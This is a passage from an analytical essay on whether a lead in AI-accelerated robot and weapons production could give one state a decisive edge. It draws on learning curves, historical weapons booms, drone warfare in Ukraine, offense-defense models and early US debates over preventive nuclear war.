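Doubling could speed up as robots became cheaper. If the cost of a robot halves, the same factories and labour yield twice as many robots, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar looked at *learning curves*, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it people have made. In computer hardware, production has to double 1 to 2.5 times before the cost halves. The range is 2 to 10 doublings in energy, and the figure is about 3 in the economy as a whole. They guess that robots would take 1 to 5 doublings.

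Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the cost halves after every three doublings, which halves the doubling time. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years, A has 512 times as many robots as it started with, and the number doubles every six weeks.

Weekly doubling would come later still. The growth rate would have to rise 52-fold, so the cost would have to halve nearly six times.

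| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Growth in robot numbers before they double weekly |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 50-fold |
| 3 | About 140,000-fold |
| 5 | About 380 million-fold |

By early 2025, people had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. In the middle case, A would therefore have around 14 billion robots before the number began doubling every week. B would almost certainly notice that buildup, and would have years of warning if production sped up only through learning curves. Fast doubling might still arrive suddenly if AI invented a much better kind of machine.

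Davidson and Hadshar also check whether the Earth has room for that much growth. If 5 per cent of incoming sunlight powered robots that used 100 watts each, about as much as a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them, a billion times the number made so far. Extending the learning curves that far gives a doubling time of a few days in their conservative case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the aggressive case. Nothing like a factory could plausibly double in less than a second, which is a good reason not to trust a learning curve over a billionfold range.

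They therefore take their speed limit of days or weeks from animals. A fruit fly becomes an adult in about seven days at 29°C and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become about 200 adults in eight days. Rats, which are more capable than flies, can double their numbers in about six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that doubles in less than ten minutes.

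Living things show that complicated objects can copy themselves quickly. But a fly makes only flies, and it needs food that something else has made. An industry that copies itself also has to make steel, chips and power lines. Davidson and Hadshar recognise this problem and suggest that fast-breeding machines might switch to building other things when instructed by AI. Nobody knows how much the ability to build other things would slow the copying.

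### How fast weapons production has grown

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separately models two sources of new robots, ordinary production and production by other robots, and its baseline data constrain only ordinary production. Every weapons boom so far has also been ordinary production, so past booms are limited evidence of how fast output could grow if robots built more robots. In those booms, governments moved workers, buildings and materials into weapons from the rest of the economy, which can be very quick at first but slows as there is less left to move.

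The doubling times below come from comparing totals at the start and end of each period. Yearly output is what factories made in a year, while a stock is what a state still had at the end of that year.

| Weapons | Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | Yearly output | 1940–41 | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| | | 1941–42 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| | | 1942–43 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
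| | | 1943–44 | 1.1-fold | Over 6 years |
| US nuclear warheads | Stock | 1950–55 | 8-fold | 20 months |
| | | 1955–60 | 8-fold | 20 months |
| | | 1960–67 | 1.7-fold | About 9 years |
| Ukrainian drones | Yearly output | 2023–24 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| | | 2024–25 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| | | 2025–26 (plan) | 1.8-fold | 15 months |

The aircraft figures come from an official count of factory deliveries in *Aircraft and Equipment*. Output rose from 6,028 aircraft in 1940 to 95,272 in 1944. Production of combat aircraft grew faster than the total because nearly half of the aircraft built in 1940 and 1941 were trainers. Combined production of bombers and fighters doubled about every ten months over the four years.

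American aircraft production stopped growing because factories were building more than the armed forces and their allies could use, not because the country had run out of metal or factories. According to *World War II*, a history of the aircraft industry on the website GlobalSecurity, output peaked at more than 9,000 aircraft in March 1944, and the government began to cut production.

The total number built kept rising after yearly output levelled off. Factories had delivered about 159,000 aircraft by the end of 1943 and 254,000 by the end of 1944, a rise of 60 per cent in a year when output grew by only 12 per cent. These totals include every aircraft that had crashed, worn out or gone to an ally, so they overstate the stock on hand.

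Nuclear warhead counts measure a stock. The US Department of Energy's *Declassified Stockpile Data 1945 to 1994* gives the American totals up to 1961, which grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to 2,400 in 1955 and 18,600 in 1960. The US Department of Energy (2024) reports that the arsenal peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and had fallen to 3,748 by September 2023. The arsenal doubled every 20 months from 1950 to 1960, the longest run of steady doubling in the table, and that run ended while the American economy was still growing.

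### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) puts Ukraine's output of military drones at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. The government planned 7 million for 2026. Kyiv Post (2026) reports that most independent estimates for 2026 are 5 or 6 million, while TechRadar quotes President Zelensky saying that Ukraine makes 10 million a year. The latest doubling time is between nine months and three years, depending on which of these figures is right.

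Some recent reports overstate growth. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) describes deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency, which were almost 3.7 times as large as in the same period of 2025, a rise of about 270 per cent rather than 370. The figure also covers only one buyer, which may have taken over purchases that other buyers used to make.

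The fastest growth was in first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a headset. Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security (2026), so output doubled about every four months on average. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025) shows that growth had slowed to nearly 2.5-fold a year by 2025, which means output was doubling about every nine months. Production of a new weapon can double very fast while only a few thousand exist, but a lead in numbers matters least at that stage.

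Figures for Russian production come mostly from Ukraine. Ukraine's General Staff, quoted by RBC-Ukraine (2026), says that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, an increase of 3 million, which would also mean a doubling time of about 15 months. TechRadar (2026) cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments that put Russia's total drone output at only 1.2 to 1.8 million a year. These estimates are too far apart to establish how fast production is growing.

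UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jet-powered versions of its long-range Geran attack drone to producing 3,000 a month. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated monthly output at about 3,000 jet drones and 2,800 of the older propeller-driven model, according to LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026). By October, its estimate was about 4,000 jet drones and 2,000 propeller-driven ones, according to UNN's *DIU* (2026).

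Production of jet drones had grown by a third in about two months, a pace that would double it in five. But total output had risen only from 5,800 to 6,000. Russia was mostly switching production from the other model to jet drones, so a foreign analyst who counted only jet drones would have badly overestimated the growth of its arsenal.

Ukrainian intelligence put Russia's stock at about 6,200 Geran drones in both August and October, roughly one month's output. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelensky, says in UNN's *Russia produces up to 3,000 jet-powered "Shaheds" every month* that production dates on the wreckage show drones being used in attacks within a week of leaving the factory. To turn a lead in production into a large force for a first strike, a state has to save up its weapons instead of firing them.

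### What would hold production back

Building factories is the most obvious delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the normal lead time for power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, although Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in ten months. LB.ua reports that builders at Alabuga, where Russia makes Geran drones, were working around the clock with extra workers from abroad but had still not finished the new halls in September. Designs can also change before a factory is ready. A Ukrainian engineer told Bloomberg that his drones went through three generations while he set up one production line in Finland, according to *Ukraine becomes drone superpower, enters NATO markets*. AI could plan the sites and order the parts sooner, but it would need robots to speed up construction.

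Very few humanoid robots are available to build weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that manufacturers were making around 10,000 a year in early 2025. Reaching a million a year would take nearly seven doublings. Many of the humanoids built so far are companion or demonstration models that could not assemble a missile, such as the roughly 27,000 Peppers that SoftBank made.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) explores how long the automation of physical work might lag behind that of office work. In its numerical example, computers take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92. The gap comes from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing and that computing power grows by only about 20 per cent a year. If computing power doubled every year, computers would take over the physical task after about 27 years. The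 example is a good argument that the two kinds of automation could arrive far apart, but it does not forecast when either will arrive.

Machine tools (the lathes, mills and presses that shape metal parts), chips and motors have not limited drone makers that can buy more of them. Most components in Russia's Geran-5, for example, are Chinese. An industry that copies itself can't rely on buying from outside, because its suppliers have to double too. Chip plants are probably the hardest part, since they take years to build and depend on specialists in several countries. AI could design weapons that use fewer or simpler chips and keep existing machines running all night, but it would still have to get the new plants built.

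Explosives and materials come from chemical plants, which AI can help run but cannot replace. To make 4,000 jet drones a month, each with a warhead of at least 50 kilograms, Russia needs at least 200 tonnes of warheads a month for these drones alone. The Institute for the Study of War, cited in UNIAN's *Россия прячет производство "Шахедов" под землей из-за ударов Украины* (2026), describes a similar limit in carbon fibre. Russia plans to add 500 tonnes of yearly capacity by 2029, enough for 28,000 more Gerans a year, which would be a 78 per cent increase on the institute's estimate of current output. If carbon fibre is the limiting factor, Geran output would take more than three years to double.

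Energy becomes more important over time. If the factories run on solar panels that take a year to generate the energy used to make them, those panels can't power a doubling every month, however capable the robots are. Duckweed also runs on sunlight and grows much faster, so this is a limit of present technology, not of physics. AI could help by designing better panels.

Copper could also limit energy production. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that increasing the world's energy use 100-fold with solar power would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper. Known and estimated deposits hold about 6.6 billion tonnes, enough for a 33-fold increase, or five doublings. They expect better mining and substitutes to raise this limit, and they are probably right in the long run, but new mines also take time to build.

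Testing slows production even when the factory is ready. Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR* (2026) reports that Russia suspended production of its Kinzhal missile because of poor accuracy and returned defective batches of Kh-101 cruise missiles to the factory. Russia's drone output also dipped in July while factories retooled for the jet models. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most where simulations can replace experiments, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. If a fault appears only after an hour of flight, the test can't be much shorter than an hour, but AI could find the cause sooner and plan fewer tests.

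AI could relieve the shortage of trained users more than any other bottleneck. The American aircraft industry used much of its early capacity to build training aircraft because new bombers were useless without pilots. Each FPV drone likewise needs someone to fly it. Software that steers the drone can spread to a million drones as fast as factories can install it. Russia has already fitted the Geran-4 with a vision system that recognises and follows ground targets in the last part of the flight.

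A lack of money has limited Ukraine's production more than any of these. By early 2026 its industry could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), but the army received about 3 million in 2025. A deputy defence minister quoted by Kyiv Post said the country could make 20 million drones of all kinds a year if its allies paid for them. In the European Union, a German official asked why companies should build new capacity before governments promise to buy the output, according to Dagens PS's *EU halkar efter Ryssland som bygger 3 000 jetdrönare i månaden* (2026). Cheap robot labour would lower production costs, but manufacturers would still need orders.

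### Where molecular manufacturing stands

Gubrud's fifteen-minute doubling would avoid most of these delays, because tiny machines would build directly from simple chemicals. *A Matter of Size*, the US National Academies' 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme, accepted that theorists could make calculations about such systems. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast the systems would run, how many errors they would make or how much energy they would waste, and it recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

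Speed and error rate would determine the doubling time, so the review doesn't support any particular figure. It also doesn't show that molecular manufacturing is impossible.

Laboratories have since made molecules that do small parts of the job. In 2013 the chemist David Leigh and his colleagues reported a molecular machine that moves along a track and joins amino acids in a fixed order. The machine couldn't copy itself, and it took hours to add each amino acid, while a living cell adds several every second. In 2017 a team at New York University reported small rafts of folded DNA that multiplied exponentially through repeated cycles of temperature and ultraviolet light. This was real self-replication, but the researchers had to supply ready-made DNA pieces, and the rafts could only build more rafts.

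Both results are a long way from a machine that could make a missile, or even the tools to make one, so the claim that Phoenix's nanofactory could double in days still rests on calculation. AI might shorten the wait, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace some experiments in fields including chemistry and materials science. Davidson and Hadshar also say that AI might develop nanotechnology before robot factories have spread, in which case their estimate of about a year would be far too long.

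### What three months or two years would be worth

The better-supported doubling times give these force ratios:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Three-month head start | Two-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | The fastest years of a weapons boom | 1.3 | 8 |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar's adjusted estimate | 1.2 | 4 |
| 20 months | US nuclear warheads in the 1950s | 1.1 | 2.3 |
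| 2 years | Factory capital divided by value added | 1.1 | 2 |

A three-month head start gives an advantage of 30 per cent at most, and less once you count the weapons both sides already have. Gubrud's few-to-one advantage would need a head start closer to two years.

Even the two-year column overstates A's advantage, because it assumes that growth doesn't slow. Suppose A had followed the American aircraft programme, B had followed the same programme two years later, and neither side had lost any aircraft. Counting only aircraft built since each side's programme began, A would have had 73,000 at the end of 1942 and B 6,000, a ratio of twelve to one. The ratio would have fallen to six to one a year later and 3.5 to one at the end of 1944, as A's production levelled off.

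Learning curves would have the opposite effect. On the path where the first doubling takes a year and the cost halves after every three doublings, a three-month head start gives an advantage of only 1.2 to one at the beginning, but two to one after five and a quarter years. By then, a two-year head start gives an advantage of about 45 to one. B would have been producing for more than three years at that point, which would have given B time to see this coming and A time to worry about what B might do.

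## What drones, 3D printing and space weapons show about attack and defence

An advantage of 45 to one is not enough to win if the defender can hold with a fiftieth of the attacker's force. Both sides in a doubling race would also have far more weapons than any state has now, which could make attacking easier or harder.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined how an attacker's prospects change when both sides increase their investment by the same proportion. In several cases, they found that extra weapons on both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later.

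### Filling the gaps in a border

The simplest model is a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where along its border the attacker will come, so it spreads its units evenly. The attacker concentrates as many units as it can at a few points. Only so many fit, because vehicles get in each other's way and a dense crowd is an easy target for artillery. The defender fights from cover, so the attacker needs to outnumber it at a point to break through there.

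Suppose the border has ten points, at most 1,000 units fit at each, and each defending unit stops two attackers. If both sides have 1,000 units and the defender spreads its units evenly, it has 100 at each point. The attacker sends all 1,000 of its units to one point, loses 200 and gets 800 through. The table repeats this calculation for larger armies and for an attacker with eight times the defender's force.

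| Defender's units | Attackers that get through, equal forces | Attackers that get through, eight to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 6,400 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, when two equal armies both grow from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the attacker benefits because it can now break through at two points. As both armies grow further, the defender gradually covers more points. No more than 1,000 units can attack any one point, and 500 defenders can stop them. Once the defender has 500 units at every point, the attacker therefore cannot break through, even with 800 times as many units.

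The attacker's early advantage appears only when the breakthrough is measured in number of units. The share of the attacking force that breaks through never grows as armies get larger. With equal forces, it is 80 per cent at 1,000 units, 60 per cent at 2,000 and 40 per cent at 3,000. Larger armies therefore help the attacker only if it needs to get a fixed number of units through, for example to occupy a capital.

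In the model, A may also want to attack quickly, before B can fill its border, because B needs only about 2.3 doublings to go from 1,000 units to 5,000. A technology that favours defence in the long run could therefore make the first few weeks more dangerous.

The figure of 5,000 depends on the model's assumptions. If the border were twice as long, or attackers could pack in twice as densely, B would need 10,000 units. Small drones may fit together more tightly than tanks and can cross in more places. The model also covers only one round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to hold over several rounds, but they haven't explored this in depth.

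They find the same pattern in the search for exploitable software flaws. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, both sides search independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10, the attacker has about 9 that still work. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25, but if each finds 90, it again has only about 9. Better search tools could therefore help saboteurs for some time before they help a factory's defenders.

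A large enough missile attack can overwhelm a ship even if the ship fires proportionally more interceptors. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of stopping it, one missile in four gets through on average. An attack with 10 missiles then scores an average of 2.5 hits, and an attack with 1,000 scores 250. A ship that can survive ten hits would survive the 10-missile attack but not the 1,000-missile one. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so they might eventually fill the air around whatever they are defending, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

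They leave out the advantage of striking first, which they treat as a separate concept. A defender could have enough units to hold its whole border and still lose if a surprise attack destroyed them in their barracks.

### Drones over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows what happens when attack drones and defences against them both multiply. Most of the figures come from the Ukrainian military, which has an interest in reporting success.

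In mid-2024 Russia was launching about 400 long-range attack drones a month. By May 2026 it was launching nearly 7,500, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Ukraine's defences had also improved, and were stopping up to 95 per cent of the drones. If they stopped 95 per cent throughout May, about 375 got through, almost as many as Russia had launched in a month two years earlier.

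Russia then switched to faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 450 of them in June and 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data in Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*. The older propeller-driven drones flew at up to 200 km/h, and an interceptor had to be only about 30 km/h faster to catch them. According to Moskalenko (2026), *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, interceptors now need to reach at least 450 km/h, and even that is enough only when a jet drone turns or slows down to save fuel. When the Ukrainian military invited manufacturers to test faster interceptors in July, many were hard to control and some crashed.

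Ukraine has since recovered some of the lost ground. The October figures below come from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), and the November figures come from UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*.

| Period in 2026 | Older drones stopped | Jet drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| October | 89% | 66% |
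| 22–28 November | 91% | 77% |

In October about 1,600 of nearly 6,500 drones got through, more than four times the estimate for May, though Russia launched fewer drones than in May. The comparison is rough because the counts may treat decoys differently. President Zelensky also gave a lower interception rate for jet drones in late November, about 70 per cent, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones, but there is a severe shortage* (2026).

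A new design therefore seems to have helped Russia more than a large increase in numbers had. This weakens the premise that numbers decide battles, at least for air attacks. A country might gain more from leading in design than from leading in output.

A lead in design may give little advantage once the rival adapts. Lohn (2026), in *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, gives the children's game a fourth move, dynamite, which beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. If only one player has dynamite and both play as well as possible, that player's chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to just 55.6 per cent, because the other player chooses scissors more often. The player with dynamite gains mainly by playing rock against scissors.

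In Lohn's game the rival adapts immediately, but Ukraine has needed months to adapt. A leader planning a decisive attack would try to finish it before the rival adapted.

### The cost of stopping a drone

A typical Ukrainian interceptor drone costs about $2,300. Common estimates for an older Russian attack drone range from $20,000 to $50,000. Even at $20,000, a state with an eighth of its enemy's budget could afford one interceptor for every attacking drone, leaving aside radars, crews and misses. Defences that cheap would cancel out much of an eightfold lead in production.

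The comparison is less favourable near the front. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) puts a basic Molniya, a small Russian attack drone, at about $1,500 and the more sophisticated Lancet at up to $68,000. If one interceptor in three succeeds, stopping a drone costs $6,900, which is about a tenth of the Lancet's top price but more than four times the price of the Molniya.

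Ukraine's General Staff claimed to have shot down 7,225 of the 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones that Russia launched between 29 October and 4 November, or 91 per cent. It didn't say how it stopped them, so outsiders can't tell whether Ukraine spent more on stopping the drones than Russia spent on the attack. The figures also cover only a week.

Jet drones may raise the cost of defending cities. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that they threaten the cheap interceptors that keep Ukraine's air defence affordable, rather than its missile defences. A Ukrainian member of parliament quoted in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) thinks engineers can build interceptors that fly fast enough to catch jet drones, but that making them cheaply in large numbers will be hard.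 The alternative is missiles such as the American Patriot's, which cost millions of dollars each, and Ukraine is already short of them for stopping ballistic missiles.

### Stalemate on the ground

Mass-produced drones have not led to a breakthrough on the ground. Russia took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, and the two armies were still fighting along the front in November 2026. Drone operators watch the ground for many kilometres on both sides of the line and can attack almost any group of vehicles that gathers there.

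In the invasion model, this lowers the number of units an attacker can mass at one point. If the limit falls from 1,000 to 250, the defender needs 1,250 units to hold the whole border instead of 5,000. Cheap attacking weapons can therefore favour the defender overall if they make it dangerous to gather an army.

Minefields, fortifications and a shortage of soldiers on both sides have contributed to the stalemate in Ukraine, as well as drones. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of drones a year, so the war hasn't tested whether a large lead in numbers, such as eight to one, would win on the ground.

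### A surprise attack on parked bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia. The drones took off from trucks that had carried them close to the bases, one of which was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. They hit large bombers parked in the open. Russia used these bombers to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine had spent about eighteen months preparing the operation, which it called Spider's Web.

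Estimates of the damage differ widely. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including 34 per cent of the cruise-missile carriers at Russia's main air bases. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Russia admitted that aircraft had caught fire at two bases, but a deputy foreign minister said they were damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would repair them. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss, since some of the aircraft may not have been able to fly before the attack. Damage is also hard to confirm from satellite images, which can show a burnt-out bomber but may miss a hole in a wing.

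Ukraine's two figures together imply a fleet of about 120 aircraft, so by the American estimate the attack destroyed roughly 8 per cent of it. Even by Ukraine's account, about two-thirds of the bombers escaped. Russia also still had its army, its ground-launched missiles and its drone factories. It didn't need bombers to launch attack drones, and it launched far more of them in the following year.

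The attack supports the idea that cheap weapons can surprise and destroy expensive ones that stand close together, but it weakens the premise that a strike can disarm an enemy. Ukraine chose its targets well and achieved complete surprise, yet it reduced only one of Russia's several ways of attacking. Repeating the operation would also be harder, since Russia could now search trucks, build shelters and move its bombers.

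Fast production would have made the attack even less useful. Russia no longer builds the two main types of bomber that Ukraine hit, so each loss is permanent. If Russia could have doubled its fleet every month, it would have replaced even a 34 per cent loss in about eighteen days.

Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons, so Russia's nuclear arsenal didn't prevent a limited attack on part of its nuclear forces. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. This suggests that a laggard might be able to make a limited strike on a leader's weapons or factories without provoking nuclear retaliation, although Ukraine was already at war and had less to lose than a state at peace.

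### 3D printing and the purpose of a factory

B's decision to attack may depend on whether it can tell a weapons factory from a civilian one. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat this question as separate from whether attack is easier than defence, and cite the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who examined in a 2019 article how 3D printing might affect nuclear programmes.

A 3D printer builds objects in layers from digital files, so it can make a reactor part one day and a weapon part the next. A conventional factory often needs moulds and special tools, which help an inspector work out what it makes. Volpe imagines an inspector who finds a file for printing a plutonium sphere at a company that makes reactor fuel. The company says the file is for an experiment unrelated to weapons.

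Volpe thinks 3D printing matters only if it makes nuclear weapons easier, faster or less conspicuous to produce. It may not, because states could already make simple uranium centrifuges in basic machine shops. If it does, the danger depends on how well rivals can tell a peaceful nuclear programme from a weapons programme. If they can't, even a peaceful programme may provoke an arms race or a preventive attack. If they clearly can, a state can expand its nuclear industry without alarming anyone. If they can only partly tell, he expects milder suspicion of both kinds of programme.

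He also points out that 3D printing could make inspection easier. Some manufacturers already fit their machines with sensors that report how customers use them. Inspectors could use such records to check that a factory made what its owner claimed, if the owner couldn't easily falsify the records.

Suppose B starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that A is secretly arming, and then sees A build a large automated factory. If a secret weapons programme would certainly need such a factory and one in five civilian programmes would too, B should raise its estimate to about 36 per cent. That is above the one-in-three level beyond which B preferred to attack in the earlier example of a hidden build-up. Suppose A then shows inspectors clean printer records, which 95 per cent of civilian programmes could produce but only 10 per cent of weapons programmes could fake. B's suspicion falls to about 6 per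 cent.

If every civilian programme would need the same factory, seeing it should not change B's estimate. This seems to contradict Volpe's view that states are in most danger when they can't tell civilian and military programmes apart. But as in Debs and Monteiro's model, A would then be more tempted to arm in secret, so B's initial suspicion might be much higher than 10 per cent.

Volpe proposed a theory but did not test it, and in 2019 there was no public evidence that any state had used 3D printing to make nuclear weapons. The premise that a rival cannot see the build-up therefore remains untested. Nuclear programmes may also be easier to monitor than drone factories, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, while a factory that makes delivery drones may need nothing unusual to switch to armed ones.

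### Satellites and the danger of close contact

Gubrud argued that opposing machines packed closely in orbit would favour whoever struck first, because the victim would have no time to react. States can attack satellites, but they do not yet have anything like the crowded fleets he imagined.

The United States, Russia, China and India have each shot down one of their own satellites with a missile. The Russian test in 2021 left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Some military satellites can manoeuvre close to others. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied. Chyba lists ways to attack a satellite without hitting it, including lasers, microwaves, cyberattacks and radio jamming. He thinks the United States could probably trace any attack that physically struck a satellite, but might find it harder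 to identify the source of a laser attack or cyberattack.

SpaceX's Starlink internet network is by far the largest group of satellites, with more than 9,000. If 9,000 satellites were spread evenly in one layer 550 kilometres up, they would be about 260 kilometres apart. A weapon moving at ten kilometres a second would take 26 seconds to cross that gap, which is plenty of time for a radio warning. A warning could come too late if the satellites were ten metres apart, but that layer would need about six trillion of them. Reaching that number would take about 29 doublings, or nearly seven months if production doubled every week. Today's satellites are therefore too far apart to test Gubrud's claim about close contact.

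Large constellations make it harder to disarm an opponent with a first strike, at least when the attacker has to hit satellites one at a time. If each anti-satellite missile had a 90 per cent chance of success, ten missiles would destroy nine of a state's ten large satellites, but only 0.1 per cent of a network of 9,000. SpaceX can also launch more than twenty replacement satellites on a single rocket.

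Spreading out satellites doesn't protect the ground equipment and controls they depend on. About an hour before Russia's invasion in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected users to a satellite network serving Ukraine. Western governments blamed Russia. The hackers didn't have to touch the satellites, but the disruption didn't win the war, partly because Ukraine soon obtained Starlink terminals. Starlink, in turn, depends on whoever controls its network. Zelensky told the BBC that SpaceX had carried out the technical work of restricting the service in occupied parts of Ukraine, but that he didn't know who had made the political decision. An enemy that could influence or impersonate whoever controls the network might be able to disrupt it without using missiles.

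States still rely on much smaller groups of satellites to warn them of a missile attack. Chyba says that disabling these satellites could leave leaders less able to tell whether an attack had begun, which could lead them to launch nuclear weapons by mistake. An attacker might therefore disable its rival's warning satellites quite easily and still provoke the retaliation it wanted to avoid.

A large constellation could also make its owner more dangerous. Pimpale argues that cheap surveillance satellites could help a state find mobile missile launchers and destroy them in a first strike. A rival that feared this would want to attack the constellation while it was still small enough to destroy.

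## What states did with past head starts

States have faced this choice before, though with slower technology. Some watched a rival build a fleet or a nuclear programme that was still small enough to destroy. The United States had a huge nuclear lead that it knew would not last. It was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, and for several more years it had roughly ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, or more.

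### The American nuclear monopoly

The American totals below come from the US Department of Energy's declassified data. The Soviet totals are estimates from Norris and Kristensen's *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories, 1945–2010* (2010).

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Force ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | – |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | – |
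| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 18 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 17 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 10 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 | 11 |

From 1950 to 1954 the ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from 60 to 11, but the gap grew from 294 warheads to 1,553. American officials could therefore see their position as getting worse or better. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that their view of the changing balance shaped much of what they did. They felt too weak for a showdown in the winter of 1950–51, when Chinese troops were driving American forces back in Korea, and much more confident by 1953, after a large military build-up.

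Support for a preventive war reached quite high in the government. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes the case made by General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan. The report argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to eventually destroy America, so destroying that force first would be self-defence. This argument treats building first as attacking first, so if A accepted it, A would count B's first weapons factory as an attack.

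In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini wanted the United States to rethink what counts as aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed the paragraphs proposing this for President Truman's careful consideration and told him the decision was political. The defence secretary's covering letter discussed making it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" before an attack, to prevent it.

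US officials argued publicly for preventive war in 1950, the year after the first Soviet nuclear test. Navy secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post.

Buhite and Hamel (1990), in *War for Peace*, trace the American debate over preventive war as far as 1955, and Trachtenberg also finds that the question stayed open until late 1954. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. In 1954 a military planning group suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. By early 1955 official policy rejected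 preventive war outright.

### Why the United States held back

A shortage of bombs is a good explanation for American restraint in the early years. Thirteen bombs could not have defeated a country the size of the Soviet Union, and even a much larger attack looked doubtful. According to Gentile, the Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the public's will, and might strengthen it.

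The formula for the value of a first strike implies that a loss of that size sets production back by half to three-quarters of a doubling time. If Soviet industry doubled every ten years, the attack would have gained the United States five to seven years. The same attack on factories that doubled every month would have gained two or three weeks.

The Soviet army was another reason for the United States to hold back. American studies concluded that the army could easily overrun most of Western Europe, which gave the Soviet Union a powerful means of retaliation even before it had nuclear weapons. The United States might have destroyed Soviet cities and still lost the allies it wanted to protect.

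There was also a moral objection to preventive war. According to Gentile, many Americans believed strongly that their country should never strike first, so leaders who favoured a preventive war often spoke about it cryptically. The objection was mostly to starting a war, and much less to how the country would fight it. Military planners were prepared to bomb cities, and one war plan treated the suffering of civilians as a bonus.

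American leaders also couldn't be sure that war was coming. The early studies predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid a major conflict for several years. An essay from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, argues that a government can almost never be certain enough that war is inevitable to justify starting one now. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war with each other.

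No single explanation covers the whole period. The shortage of bombs had largely ended by 1954, but by then the Soviet Union had about 150 of its own. The United States never had a large arsenal at a time when the Soviet Union could do little harm in return. The moral objection lasted throughout, but its effect is hard to measure because leaders had other good reasons not to attack. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into years when the military was planning mainly to win a war.

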